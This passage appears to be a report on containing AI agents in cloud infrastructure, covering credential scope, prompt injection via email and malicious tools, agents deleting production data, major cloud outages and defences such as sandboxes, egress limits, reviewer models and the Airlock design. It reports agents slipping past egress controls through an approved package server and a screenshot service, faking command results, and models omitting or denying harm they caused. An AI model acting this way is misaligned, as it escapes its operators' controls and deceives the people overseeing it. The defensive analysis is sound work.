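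Suppose a hospital's agent issues a command to delete the appointments database. It does so inside its own VM, so the hypervisor has nothing to block. The request leaves by a network route that the hospital opened for the agent's work. The identity service confirms that the credential is genuine, has not expired and covers deletion, and the database carries out the command. Each layer has worked correctly, but none of them checks whether the hospital wanted the appointments deleted.

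*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off their coding agents' requests for approval because the interruptions slowed them down. Their working environments also held credentials that gave access to production databases. Two of the agents deleted temporary tables from production systems, which the developers meant to rebuild. Nothing of value was lost, and the organisation did not treat the deletions as security incidents. But an agent that deleted a table of patient data would have used the same command and permissions, and left a very similar record.

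The blast radius of a credential depends on what it can reach, what it can do there and how long it stays valid. Organisations often widen it for convenience. A standing permission remains in force even when the agent has no task that needs it, so a mistake or an attack can use it at any time. A shared credential carries the permissions that all its users need, so a fault in one agent can affect everything those permissions cover, and revoking the credential stops the other users too. OpenAI's shared credential for its package server had some of these drawbacks.

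An agent inherits permissions when it acts as the person who started it. A hospital administrator may have gained access to dozens of systems over ten years but use only three in a normal week. An agent running under the administrator's account can access all of them, and the administrator's routine doesn't limit which ones it uses. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) calls this a hack, and Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* calls the access unauthorised, so it isn't a clear case of an agent using permissions it had. Wang and colleagues' reconstruction is more relevant to inherited access, because they gave five models a browser with a saved sign-in. The models used it to enter the portal's restricted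 area in 14 of 15 sessions.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An attacker who cannot get a credential may be able to use an agent's through prompt injection. This works because a model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Suppose a bank's agent summarises emailed complaints, and an attacker sends one containing an instruction, hidden from human readers, to collect other customers' details and send them elsewhere. If the model follows the instruction, the runtime performs each step with the bank's credentials. The attacker never logs in, and the database receives what looks like a normal request from the bank's agent.

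Researchers showed in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. The user did not have to click on anything in the email, but did have to make a request that led Copilot to retrieve it. Copilot failed to keep the outsider's text separate from the user's instructions. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records the case as a demonstration because nobody has documented harm to a customer.

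Most known attacks of this type are demonstrations too. Wang and colleagues count 89 attacks that researchers have demonstrated on real products, 76 of which were prompt injections. They also count 72 cases of real harm, only two of which were prompt injections. Attackers may have found easier methods so far. The count of two may also be too low, because a company quickly notices a missing database but may never notice that an agent sent a copy of its records to a stranger.

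Newer models resist the published attacks fairly well. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 known exploits, five current models caused harm in two of 180 sessions, although the hidden text usually reached the model. Five of the eight exploits the researchers tried on GPT-4.1-mini, an older and cheaper model, worked on it. A hospital's supplier might use such a model to save money, and a real attacker could also try text that newer models have not been trained to refuse.

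Malicious add-ons worked much better than hidden text. The five models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions with a tool or extension that was malicious from the start or became malicious after the user approved it. In one reconstruction, the system approved a tool by name, and a changed version of the tool caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions. When the system instead checked the tool's description for changes before each use, harm fell to zero.

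### A bank with 40 data stores

Suppose the bank keeps 20 million customer records, split evenly across 40 data stores. The agent that handles complaints about card payments needs only two of the stores. The bank could give it one long-lived credential that opens all 40, which is quicker to set up and never interrupts the work. Alternatively, it could give the agent a new credential for each job that opens only the two stores for an hour.

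The agent now follows a hidden instruction to harm the bank. The figures below assume it can copy 2,000 records a second, or 10 a second if it is trying to avoid notice. They also assume it needs nine seconds to delete a store, the time reported for the Cursor agent's deletion.

| | Long-lived credential, 40 stores | One hour's access, two stores |
|---|---|---|
| Records within reach | 20 million | 1 million |
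| Copied after 5 minutes at full speed | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Copied after an hour at full speed | 7.2 million | 1 million |
| Time to copy everything at full speed | 2 hours 47 minutes | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| Copied slowly before access ends | All 20 million, in 23 days | 36,000 |
| Time to delete every store | 6 minutes | 18 seconds |

For the first eight minutes, the bank loses the same number of records with either credential. After that, the narrow credential exposes no more records, while the broad one exposes another 120,000 a minute until somebody stops the agent. If the bank needed an hour to raise the alarm and shut the agent down, as OpenAI's new procedure may, it would lose over seven times as many records with the broad credential. To keep that loss to a million, staff would have to stop the agent within 8 minutes and 20 seconds. With the narrow credential, the loss would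 stay below a million however long they took.

The limit on stores provides nearly all the protection against a fast theft, since the agent can empty both stores well within the hour. The time limit matters more against a slow theft. An agent copying 10 records a second might look like an ordinary busy program, and with a standing credential it could copy every customer's records in just over three weeks. The one-hour limit prevents this unless the agent can renew its own access without anyone checking why.

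With either credential, staff would not have time to prevent deletion. The bank would have to withhold permission to delete, which an agent that answers complaints should never need, or keep backups that the agent can't access with its credentials.

### Are these ordinary administrator errors?

Amazon's defence of Kiro applies to most of these cases. Administrators deleted the wrong database long before agents existed, and Amazon and Replit responded with old protections against human mistakes, a second reviewer and a separate test database. Some reports also blame an agent for what a person did. One example is Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Wang and colleagues found that the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

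Agents are unusual in how fast they get from a misunderstanding to a command, not in how fast the command runs. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged deletion by Claude Code at about 470 files a second, but a person who types one careless command can delete files just as quickly. A person might first stop to read an error message or ask a colleague, whereas an agent can take thousands of steps before anyone knows, as SiliconANGLE's analysts point out. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, has warned that agents can create risks faster than human overseers can catch them, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Are Racing Into AI Faster Than Security Can Follow*.

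Some damage goes unnoticed for months. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up a small database on Azure. The agent chose a database meant for large companies and duplicated other services without warning. The developer discovered this six months later from a $2,400 bill for work that should have cost about $30.

Al Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 problem reports about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use. They rated 326 of these as high or critical severity, and 170 involved lost data. Wang and colleagues found 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Some of that increase must come from wider use and greater press interest. Both studies show that the problem is real, but neither gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed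 safely over the same period. Kumar and colleagues, who list 92 failures without an attacker, warn against treating such counts as failure rates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also finds little evidence on frequency, but argues that an exposed production system needs urgent attention anyway.

In controlled tests across all 108 of Wang and colleagues' reconstructions, the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions. When the researchers removed the hazard that the report had blamed, the rate fell to at most 1%. This supports Amazon's view that the surroundings matter most. The rates do not apply to ordinary work, because every scenario came from a case that had already gone wrong. The researchers also didn't test human administrators on the same scenarios, so the results can't show whether people would have done better.

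Two results suggest that agents need different handling from people. In the scenarios where the models failed most often, they still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions when the user's message repeated the relevant rule. A warning that named both the danger and its consequence worked better. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one session in 40, though other models still did so in up to 62%. A bank that relies on written rules to restrain its staff therefore can't assume that those rules will restrain an agent.

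Agents also can't be relied on to report their own mistakes. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash left the harm out of its final message or denied it. Some agents also act against their users' intentions knowingly. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 such cases, 25 of which also involved deception. An administrator who deletes the wrong database may hide it too, but would still have to face colleagues. If an agent deletes it and doesn't say so, the bank might first learn of the loss from its customers.

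## How failures in a shared cloud reach hospitals, banks and government offices

A bank that restricts every credential it gives its own agents can still be unable to take payments if its cloud provider fails. The large outages of October 2025 and November 2026 are useful evidence because a fault that an agent set off would probably spread in the same ways, although nobody has shown that an agent caused any of them.

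### How much depends on a few clouds

Banks have the best figures because regulators collect them. In February 2025, ECB Banking Supervision, which oversees the eurozone's largest banks, reported that nearly all of them had contracts for critical functions that run in the cloud. Their spending on cloud outsourcing had risen 13.5% since the ECB's 2023 analysis. In Britain, the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as companies so widely used by financial firms that a failure at one could disrupt several firms or markets at once. A Bank of England survey published in 2020 found that about 70% of banks and 80% of insurers that rented cloud infrastructure relied on two providers, according to Claims Journal's *Tech Giants Face More BOE Scrutiny Under Supplier Risk Rules* (2024). These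 figures don't measure how many firms could keep operating without their provider.

The evidence on health services is mostly about contracts. *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage* (Lowden and Pye, 2026) reports that NHS England signed a five-year deal with Microsoft in 2023 and agreed this year to give Microsoft's Copilot assistant to half a million staff. The NHS in Scotland and Wales also has Microsoft contracts, while Northern Ireland buys its technology regionally and relies less on Microsoft. These contracts cover email and office software, so they are little evidence of where hospitals keep patient records.

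Some government offices can use restricted regions, separate from the commercial regions where members of the public can run agents. AWS GovCloud and Azure Government serve US agencies and their contractors, and have their own accounts, credentials and control planes, so an agency in GovCloud should still be able to sign in if the commercial identity service failed. But a provider may run much the same software in both kinds of region, so both could have the same defect. Many public bodies also buy ordinary commercial cloud services.

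### AWS on 20 October 2025

The AWS outage began in Northern Virginia at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, which was 7:48 the next morning in Britain. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database service that customers and many of AWS's own systems use. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS uses software to update them.

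One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. Before it starts work, each Enactor checks once that its list is newer than the one in use. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked, a second Enactor applied a much newer list and began to delete old ones. The slow Enactor's check was now out of date, and it overwrote the new list with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old list as obsolete, which left DynamoDB's main name in the region with no addresses. The records were now inconsistent and no Enactor could repair them, so engineers had to.

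AWS ran three Enactors so that updates would continue if one failed, but having more than one also made the collision possible.

| Time since the fault | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Customers began to have trouble signing in and obtaining temporary credentials |
| 50 minutes | Engineers identified DNS as the source |
| 1 hour 37 minutes | Sign-in returned to normal |
| 2 hours 37 minutes | Engineers had restored all the DNS records |
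| 4 hours 26 minutes | Engineers slowed incoming requests and began restarting the system that manages physical hosts |
| 5 hours 40 minutes | Some new VMs could start again, though many soon lacked a working network connection |
| 9 hours 48 minutes | Engineers stopped load balancers from automatically removing machines that seemed unhealthy |
| 14 hours 2 minutes | New VMs started normally |
| 14 hours 32 minutes | The main event ended |
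| 28 hours 17 minutes | The last stuck data warehouses recovered |

More than four-fifths of the main outage's duration came after engineers had repaired the original fault. AWS's host-management system holds a lease on each physical machine, which it renews every few minutes using DynamoDB. The leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB recovered, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. New VMs then waited for their network settings, and the software that checks the health of load balancers treated some of these delays as machine failures and removed working capacity, which caused more connection errors.

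VMs that were already running stayed healthy throughout, but other AWS services had problems. Callers to organisations that use Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre service, got busy tones, error messages or silence. Redshift, a service for analysing large datasets, couldn't start replacements for machines whose credentials had expired, so some customers' systems stayed unavailable.

The effects also reached regions outside Virginia, where some customers could not sign in to AWS's management website. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers everywhere lost one way of signing in to their databases, because a defect made Redshift depend on the identity service in Virginia.

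AWS did not name affected customers in its account, so the harm to hospitals can't be measured from it. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists the payment app Venmo and OpenAI's ChatGPT among the services that went down. In Britain, customers of Lloyds Bank and users of the tax authority's website had trouble. Although AWS has a region in London, these organisations or their suppliers presumably depended on something in Virginia. A hospital could similarly depend on another region without knowing it.

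### Microsoft's email in November 2026

On Thursday 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365's email service, Exchange Online, stopped working for most of its users. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, puts the number at 450 million.

Connections to Exchange pass through a set of gateway servers. A software change that Microsoft made to these servers in July contained a defect that could make them lock up under heavy load. According to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), Microsoft's tests missed the defect because the test servers had fewer processor cores. By 12 November nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software, had moved onto the same servers about 15 hours earlier. Then US use reached its daily peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says these conditions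 would have been harmless without the defect.

As servers locked up, Microsoft's software sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then locked up too, until more than 80% had stopped responding. Santiago and Chicago failed first, and London, Brazil and India followed in under 20 minutes, according to traffic data from broadband providers. Microsoft divides its network into partitions that should contain a regional failure, but they did not contain this one. Teams and several other services could switch to a different gateway, but Exchange could not, "for scale reasons", according to Microsoft's preliminary report, reproduced in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

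Restarting the servers was not enough, because phones and computers kept trying to reconnect. Connection attempts rose as much as 68% above normal while responses fell to about 73% below normal, and each server that came back was immediately overwhelmed. Infoblox calls this a "metastable failure", an engineering term for when waiting traffic keeps a system down after the original fault has gone. Infoblox counts nearly 18 hours from the collapse until traffic began to recover. Microsoft's final report, summarised in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, dates the first effects more than an hour earlier and the last ones to Friday afternoon, almost 24 hours in total.

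GP practices, pharmacies and ambulance services in the UK reported problems, and many told patients not to email them. Pharmacies lost access to the NHS email system they use to contact GP practices (Marshall, 2026, *UK pharmacies hit by Microsoft outage*). The outage affected at least 17 public bodies in Scotland (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Schools, NHS services and GP practices across Scotland disrupted*). It also affected the UK Supreme Court and the city governments of New York, Austin and Baltimore (ABC News, 2026, *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities*).

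Most of these organisations kept working. A Toronto hospital network said patient care was unaffected, and the Supreme Court could still receive documents through its own website. Ireland's health service said on Friday that its services had not suffered so far (The Irish Times, *HSE services affected as global Microsoft outage hits Ireland*, 2026).

On 13 November a faulty dosing system put too much chlorine into a German hotel's pool. The hotel's monitoring system detected this and emailed a warning, which never arrived. *Email stopped for a day* (Heaton, 2026), citing The Register, reports that paramedics checked more than 15 people and five went to hospital. The staff might have acted sooner if the alarm had also gone to a phone or a siren. A hospital that sends alarms about a drug refrigerator by email could have the same weakness, wherever it keeps its patient records. Heaton notes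 that, besides email, the website where customers check the status of Microsoft's services was disrupted.

### The other November outages

Several other large systems failed within a week. The table draws on Deutscher and on Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*.

| Date | System | Effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Workday, which sells personnel and finance software | More than 10,000 companies affected | An unintended connection between its disaster-recovery system and its live databases |
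| 13 November | US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Nationwide halt to departures; more than 12,000 cancelled flights | Routers overloaded with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers unable to log in or move money for much of the day | A software bug in systems on the bank's own premises |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Pay and iCloud disrupted | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Classified internal network down | Not published |

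At least two of these failures happened outside the public cloud. Chase's bug was in its own computers, and it also affected customers of other banks who were exchanging money with Chase. A bank that leaves the cloud therefore still depends on the other banks it deals with. The FAA's trouble began when work at a site in Arkansas flooded an older part of its network with data.

US officials ruled out an attack. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and linked to maintenance and technical changes, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft said that its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. No official or company has blamed an agent for any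 of the outages.

Clayton also suggested an indirect link to AI. AI models have found thousands of software flaws in recent months, so companies are installing many more patches and have less time to test each one. Senator Mark Warner has given a similar explanation. The explanation is plausible, but the published causes give it little support. The Microsoft defect was more than three months old, the FAA was replacing network equipment, and neither Chase nor Apple has blamed a security patch.

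Mark Giles, research director at the company that runs the outage tracker Downdetector, thinks the timing was mostly coincidence. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that outages have become less common since about 2022 in Downdetector's US and UK data. Downdetector counts users' complaints and cannot identify causes, so this is evidence against a general rise in outages but not against patching as the cause of a particular one.

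Outsiders can do little to settle the question. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the US board that used to review major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, and that the organisations that failed are mostly investigating themselves. Microsoft first blamed a network upgrade. Its preliminary report attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, and its final report attributed it to planned maintenance. Early explanations often change for innocent reasons, but nobody outside Microsoft can easily check the latest one.

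### Why a private host would not have helped

If a hospital had rented a private AWS host with a flawless hypervisor in Northern Virginia in October 2025, its VMs would have kept running, as other customers' did. But if its records software kept data in DynamoDB, the software could not have reached the database, because DNS returned no address for it. The hospital's administrators might also have been unable to sign in to AWS to find out what was wrong.

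A VM that crashed during the night would have been hard to replace, because AWS's host-management system could not properly start or stop VMs on a machine whose lease had expired. A private host presumably needs a lease too.

Temporary credentials, usually an advantage, became a drawback because software has to keep renewing them and the AWS service that issues them had errors and delays for two periods of about an hour and a half each. A credential that lasted only an hour could have expired in either period with no replacement available. One that lasted eight hours would have been more likely to outlast the fault, but a thief could also have used it for longer.

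A hypervisor was even less able to prevent the November failure, because an Exchange customer rents a mailbox rather than a machine, and every mailbox is behind the same gateway. Most measures that separate tenants protect the privacy and integrity of their data. A provider can do this perfectly without making any progress on keeping the service available.

### How an agent could cause or worsen an outage

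Agents can overload a shared server, as OpenAI's did in July when they made the company's internal package server unavailable. Both outages showed that shared cloud services can also collapse under load. No public report describes agents overloading a major cloud's shared services badly enough to stop a critical service.

*Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026) attributes most major cloud incidents to three broad problems: overload, networking, and security systems that lock out legitimate users. Agents could make overload more likely. When a person sees an error page, they may wait before trying again, but an agent trained to persist may retry at once or try several other ways to do the same task.

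Suppose a shared service normally runs at 70% of capacity, and agents send a fifth of its requests. Then something slows the service down, and a tenth of its servers fail. All the figures here are invented except the 68% increase in the last row, which is the peak rise in connection attempts during the Exchange outage.

| How customers' software reacts | Load with every server working | Load after a tenth of servers fail |
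|---|---|---|
| No change | 70% | 78% |
| Agents triple their requests | 98% | 109% |
| Quotas hold agents to twice their usual rate | 84% | 93% |
| All software retries as it did in November | 118% | 131% |

In this example, persistent agents turn a survivable fault into an overload, and a quota prevents the overload. The last row shows that ordinary email programs can do more damage by themselves if enough of them retry, so agents are not necessarily the cause of an overload.

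Agents could also use up capacity that a critical service needs. A provider that packs mostly idle agent sandboxes tightly relies on them not all becoming active at once. If a regional failure activated them together, or sent them all to the next region, they would compete with hospitals trying to start replacement VMs there. This is conjecture, and the "insufficient capacity" errors that customers got in October aren't evidence for it, because AWS had machines available but had lost its leases on them.

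A provider's own agents might do more harm, because they can have permission to change shared systems. Amazon's disputed Kiro disruption is the closest observed case, but it was small. The October failure shows how large such a mistake could be. AWS's Enactors were ordinary programs doing work they had permission to do, and together they removed a whole region's route to its database service. An agent with the same permission could do the same, perhaps in a way that was harder for its designers to foresee.

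Hochstein has long suspected that major failures often start with somebody's attempt to fix a minor one, because people rarely practise such repairs and have poor tools for them. A provider that uses agents to respond to incidents would give them this kind of work. Agents might do it well. AWS's engineers needed 50 minutes to find the DNS fault, and an agent that found it in five could have kept many leases from expiring. But the engineers also took care not to make the later problems worse, and an agent under pressure to finish might be less careful.

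| Route | What people have observed | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | Agents overloaded one company's internal server; ordinary software's retries prolonged the Exchange outage | Agents overloading a public cloud's shared services |
| Exhausted capacity | A control-plane fault stopped customers from starting new VMs | Agents' demand leaving a hospital without replacement machines |
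| A provider's own agents | A small disruption at AWS, whose cause Amazon disputes | An agent taking down an identity service or a region's control plane |
| Hurried patching | OVHcloud's urgent restarts interrupted its customers | AI-discovered flaws causing the November outages |
| An attack on the control plane | OpenAI's agents misused valid credentials in OpenAI's own account | An agent breaking into the provider's systems |

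### Quotas and separate regions

Cloud providers can reply that they designed their systems to handle customers whose software malfunctions or uses too many resources. Quotas limit how many machines an account can create and how quickly it can send requests. Regions run largely independently, so a failure in Virginia should not affect Frankfurt. The Stack's *Bank of England warns AI could exacerbate concentration risk* reports that technology chiefs in finance no longer consider the ability to switch between cloud providers essential, partly because whole regions so rarely fail.

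The October outage mostly supports this reply. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell behind. The problems that spread to other regions mainly affected sign-in and ended within two hours. AWS also recovered partly by slowing new requests, which let its host-management system catch up.

Quotas apply to each customer separately, however, so ten thousand customers whose agents all react to the same error can overload a service while each stays within its limit. Customer quotas also could not have reduced the queue that overwhelmed AWS's host-management system, because it came from AWS's own recovery work. AWS has since promised limits that depend on the queue's length, which would address this better. It is also limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

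The November failure is harder for the providers to explain away because Microsoft had regional partitions and the failure still crossed them in minutes. It spread because Microsoft's software responded to trouble in one place by sending the traffic elsewhere. Customers pay for this rerouting, and it is usually the right response, but it becomes dangerous when the servers that receive the traffic have the same defect as those that failed.

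Fixing a fault in one service does not remove other services' dependence on it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure, in September 2015, in the same part of the US, which also spread from DynamoDB to services that relied on it. Ten years later, a different fault spread in much the same way. Outsiders can compare the two because AWS commits to publishing a summary whenever a large share of control-plane requests fail. AWS need not report smaller failures and near misses there, although they would be the best early sign that agents were adding to the strain.

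A hospital that wants to rely on regional separation has to check that it can switch regions during an outage. During the October outage, a hospital with a complete second copy of its systems in Ohio might still have been unable to use it for the first hour and a half if its staff had to sign in through Virginia.

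## What stronger containment would stop and what it costs

Cloud companies already sell most of the measures that people propose for agents. Prices vary enormously, and the most expensive measures would have prevented few past incidents. The monthly figures below use US list prices from late 2026 and a 30-day month.

### Isolating the agent's code

Prasakis distinguishes between a sandbox's "south" boundary with the machine it runs on and its "north" boundary with everything it can reach over a network. Moving an agent from a container to a microVM strengthens only the south boundary, so the agent can still send patients' data to a stranger if its network connection allows it.

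Cost is no longer a good reason to avoid microVMs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* gives an example of a ten-minute session that costs $0.0067. The agent spends nine of those minutes waiting for its model, its tools or a person, and AWS charges for processor time only while the agent is computing and for memory only while the agent is using it. Inconvenience may matter more than price. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, and many complained about setting one up or sharing files with it. The survey mostly reached the researcher's contacts and fellow students, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

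Sole tenancy keeps other customers off the machine, which blocks both escapes and processor leaks between companies. AWS sells it in two forms. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*, a customer can pay an hourly rate for each dedicated VM plus $2 an hour ($1,440 a month) for each region, however many such VMs it runs there. The other form is a whole host, which costs the same however many VMs the customer puts on it, according to *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Host pricing and billing*. *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts pricing* shows that one common type holds 24 VMs of a size that AWS normally rents for $0.289 an hour each. A hospital might therefore expect to pay about $5,000 a month for that host, or twice as much if it wanted a spare.

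Google Cloud also rents whole servers, but the smallest has 60 virtual processors (vCPUs), far more than a small clinic needs. Google charges a premium for this service, which was 10% when the service began, according to SiliconANGLE (2018).

Under AWS's cheaper option, dedicated VMs never share a machine with another account's VMs, but they may share one with ordinary VMs from the same account. A hospital that paid extra to run its records system on dedicated VMs and ran its agents on ordinary VMs in the same account could easily overlook this and end up with both on one machine.

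Confidential computing costs much less. At the rates in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*, the surcharge for a VM with 8 vCPUs and 32 gibibytes of memory is about $24 a month with AMD's current technology, SEV-SNP, and $30 with Intel's. An attacker who escaped from a neighbouring VM and took over the host should be unable to read the protected VM's memory. The attacker could still crash the host, and some side channels would remain.

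A hospital worried about other people's agents should put its records system in a confidential VM. Putting only the agent in one would hide the agent from the host, which is of little use when the agent is the danger. Google Cloud also has to restart some confidential VMs during maintenance, because it cannot move them between machines while they are running. Its sole-tenant servers need maintenance every four to six weeks.

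### Limiting what the agent can reach

A separate cloud account gives an agent its own identity, permissions and quotas, so it can't inherit an administrator's access to the hospital's main account or use up that account's quota. It also solves the problem with AWS's dedicated VMs. Providers don't generally charge for an extra account, but somebody has to maintain it, and every connection back to the main account restores some of the risk. An agent that sorts referral letters could often work from a daily copy of the clinic lists instead of connecting to the patient database.

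Egress limits protect the north boundary only if the agent cannot change them. In July, OpenAI's agents got around its limits through the package server, which they had permission to use, so a list of approved destinations is only as safe as the weakest service on it. Even services that look harmless can pass information along. OpenAI found that its agents had used a public web page screenshot service and read stolen data from the screenshots.

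Basic firewall rules usually cost nothing, while a firewall that inspects traffic costs extra. Staff time may be the larger expense. A coding agent regularly needs packages from new sources, and if every request takes a day to approve, programmers will press for a longer list of allowed sources or look for a way around the restrictions.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but they don't restrict what an agent does while they are valid. AWS provides its credential service free to agents that use its runtime or gateway, and otherwise charges one cent per thousand credentials. Another system can undo the benefit by issuing long-lived tokens. On 9 July, three days after OpenAI withdrew the credential that its research workloads had shared, agents obtained anonymous access tokens, valid for a year, from the rebuilt package server. Their later attempts to gain administrator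 rights failed.

### Watching an agent and stopping it

The cheapest form of outside control is a fixed rule that is checked before each action. AWS charges $1 to check 40,000 tool calls against a customer's rules. A rule that forbids an agent from deleting tables works even if the deletion would take only seconds.

Fixed rules cannot determine whether an unusual but permitted action makes sense, so some companies use a second model to check. In the "auto-review" mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, another model examines tool calls that need extra permissions and either blocks a risky call or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tested from the Hugging Face incident. This is encouraging, but the second model might miss the same risks as the first, and even one missed action can be enough to cause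 harm.

Having a model read everything is also the first of these controls that costs more than the agent's computer. At AWS's rates, a model can read a record of 15,000 tokens (fragments of words) and write a short assessment for about four cents, six times the price of the microVM session. Those rates are for a service built to grade the quality of agents' work, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of security monitoring.

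Recovery can help when prevention fails. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that copies an agent's working files before each risky command and restores them if the command fails. The prototype restored the files in all 20 tests. Copying 250 megabytes added 1.8 seconds to an installation that normally took 4.7 seconds. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but those timings imply nearly 40%.

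The prototype keeps the result of any command that finishes without an error, so if an agent deletes the wrong files, they are still lost unless the command is on a list of forbidden ones. It also cannot undo a sent email or a change to another company's system, as Yan acknowledges. Backups outside the agent's reach are still necessary.

### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI is rebuilding its research systems on the assumption that any one workload, service or machine may be compromised. It now requires high-risk model code to run in VM-based sandboxes. Two independent sets of network controls restrict that code, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. OpenAI is also adding safeguards to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

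The new network rules also cover indirect connections, which is probably the most important change because the agents got out that way in July. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except through a controlled service that supplies stored web content for particular jobs. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these workloads can still use.

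OpenAI has also changed its response rules. Its most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. Under the 30-minute rule for pausing flagged activity, the responders who let a suspicious test continue in June would have needed a good reason to do so.

The rule still depends on somebody answering the page. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers, and on tools that can halt every run of a particular agent or test at once. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. These additions would be useful because OpenAI's own shutdown in July took at least ten days.

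OpenAI describes much of this work as unfinished and gives no costs. Some of it would be excessive for a hospital, whose agents should have the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for its tests. But a hospital could adopt two of the changes cheaply. It could check which approved services might relay an agent's traffic, and let its night staff stop an agent without first proving that something is wrong.

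### Airlock

OpenAI's changes add more barriers around the agent. The Airlock design, which Abdollahi and colleagues published in November 2026, is meant to keep the last barrier working even if the agent takes over its own VM and the host it runs on.

The agent and its tools run in one confidential VM, which has no network card or disk of its own. It is connected only to a second confidential VM, through a channel for network traffic and a file system. When the agent tries to contact a website, the second VM checks the request against the user's rules, opens the connection itself and passes the data back. The agent holds only dummy credentials. The second VM replaces them with real ones in requests to approved destinations, so the agent can use a password without being able to copy it.

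The second VM also sends a record of the agent's activity to a remote ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection cannot open until the ledger has stored its record. If the agent later broke into the second VM, it could falsify future records but not those already in the ledger. With this ledger, investigators of the July incident, who had to deal with faked command results, would have had a more reliable account of which outside addresses the agents contacted. The account would still have been incomplete because Airlock doesn't record every step of the agent's computing.

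Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 ordinary agent tasks six times each, with and without the second VM.

| Measurement | Without Airlock | With Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds (7% longer) |
| Average time per task with the ledger | – | 95.0 seconds (a further 4%) |
| Part of the task spent on local work | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds (33% longer) |
| Speed of bulk transfers through the network channel | Baseline | 51–70% lower |
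| Small writes that must reach the disk immediately | Baseline | 35% fewer per second |

Slower transfers hardly affect an ordinary task, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Even the slowest transfers ran at 4.1 gigabits a second, which would move a 500-megabyte medical scan in about a second. The second VM's resource use might be a bigger drawback, since it took one of three vCPUs and a third of the memory in these tests. A provider that packs agents tightly onto its machines might notice that more than the longer tasks, although a larger agent would not necessarily need a proportionally larger second VM.

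These results come from a small Arm development board that imitates the necessary processor features in software, because no commercial processor that had them was available. The researchers expect real hardware to be faster. Versions for Intel and AMD processors, which run much of today's cloud, would need those companies' cooperation.

Airlock also leaves covert channels open. An agent working with a compromised host could pass it information by timing certain device requests or competing for shared hardware. The host can still slow down or stop either VM. The design also adds about 12,600 lines of code, much of it in components that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

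Airlock makes good rules much harder to evade, but people still have to write them. The most important threat it doesn't cover is the misuse of services that the rules allow. If OpenAI had used Airlock in July and approved the package server as a destination, agents could still have attacked the server through the second VM. A hospital's agent with permission to change appointments could still cancel all of them.

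### Which failures each measure would have stopped

Few of these measures have been tested under controlled conditions against a real incident, so most of the assessments below are judgements. The last column gives the reason for each.

| Failure | Would probably have stopped or limited it | Would have made little difference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
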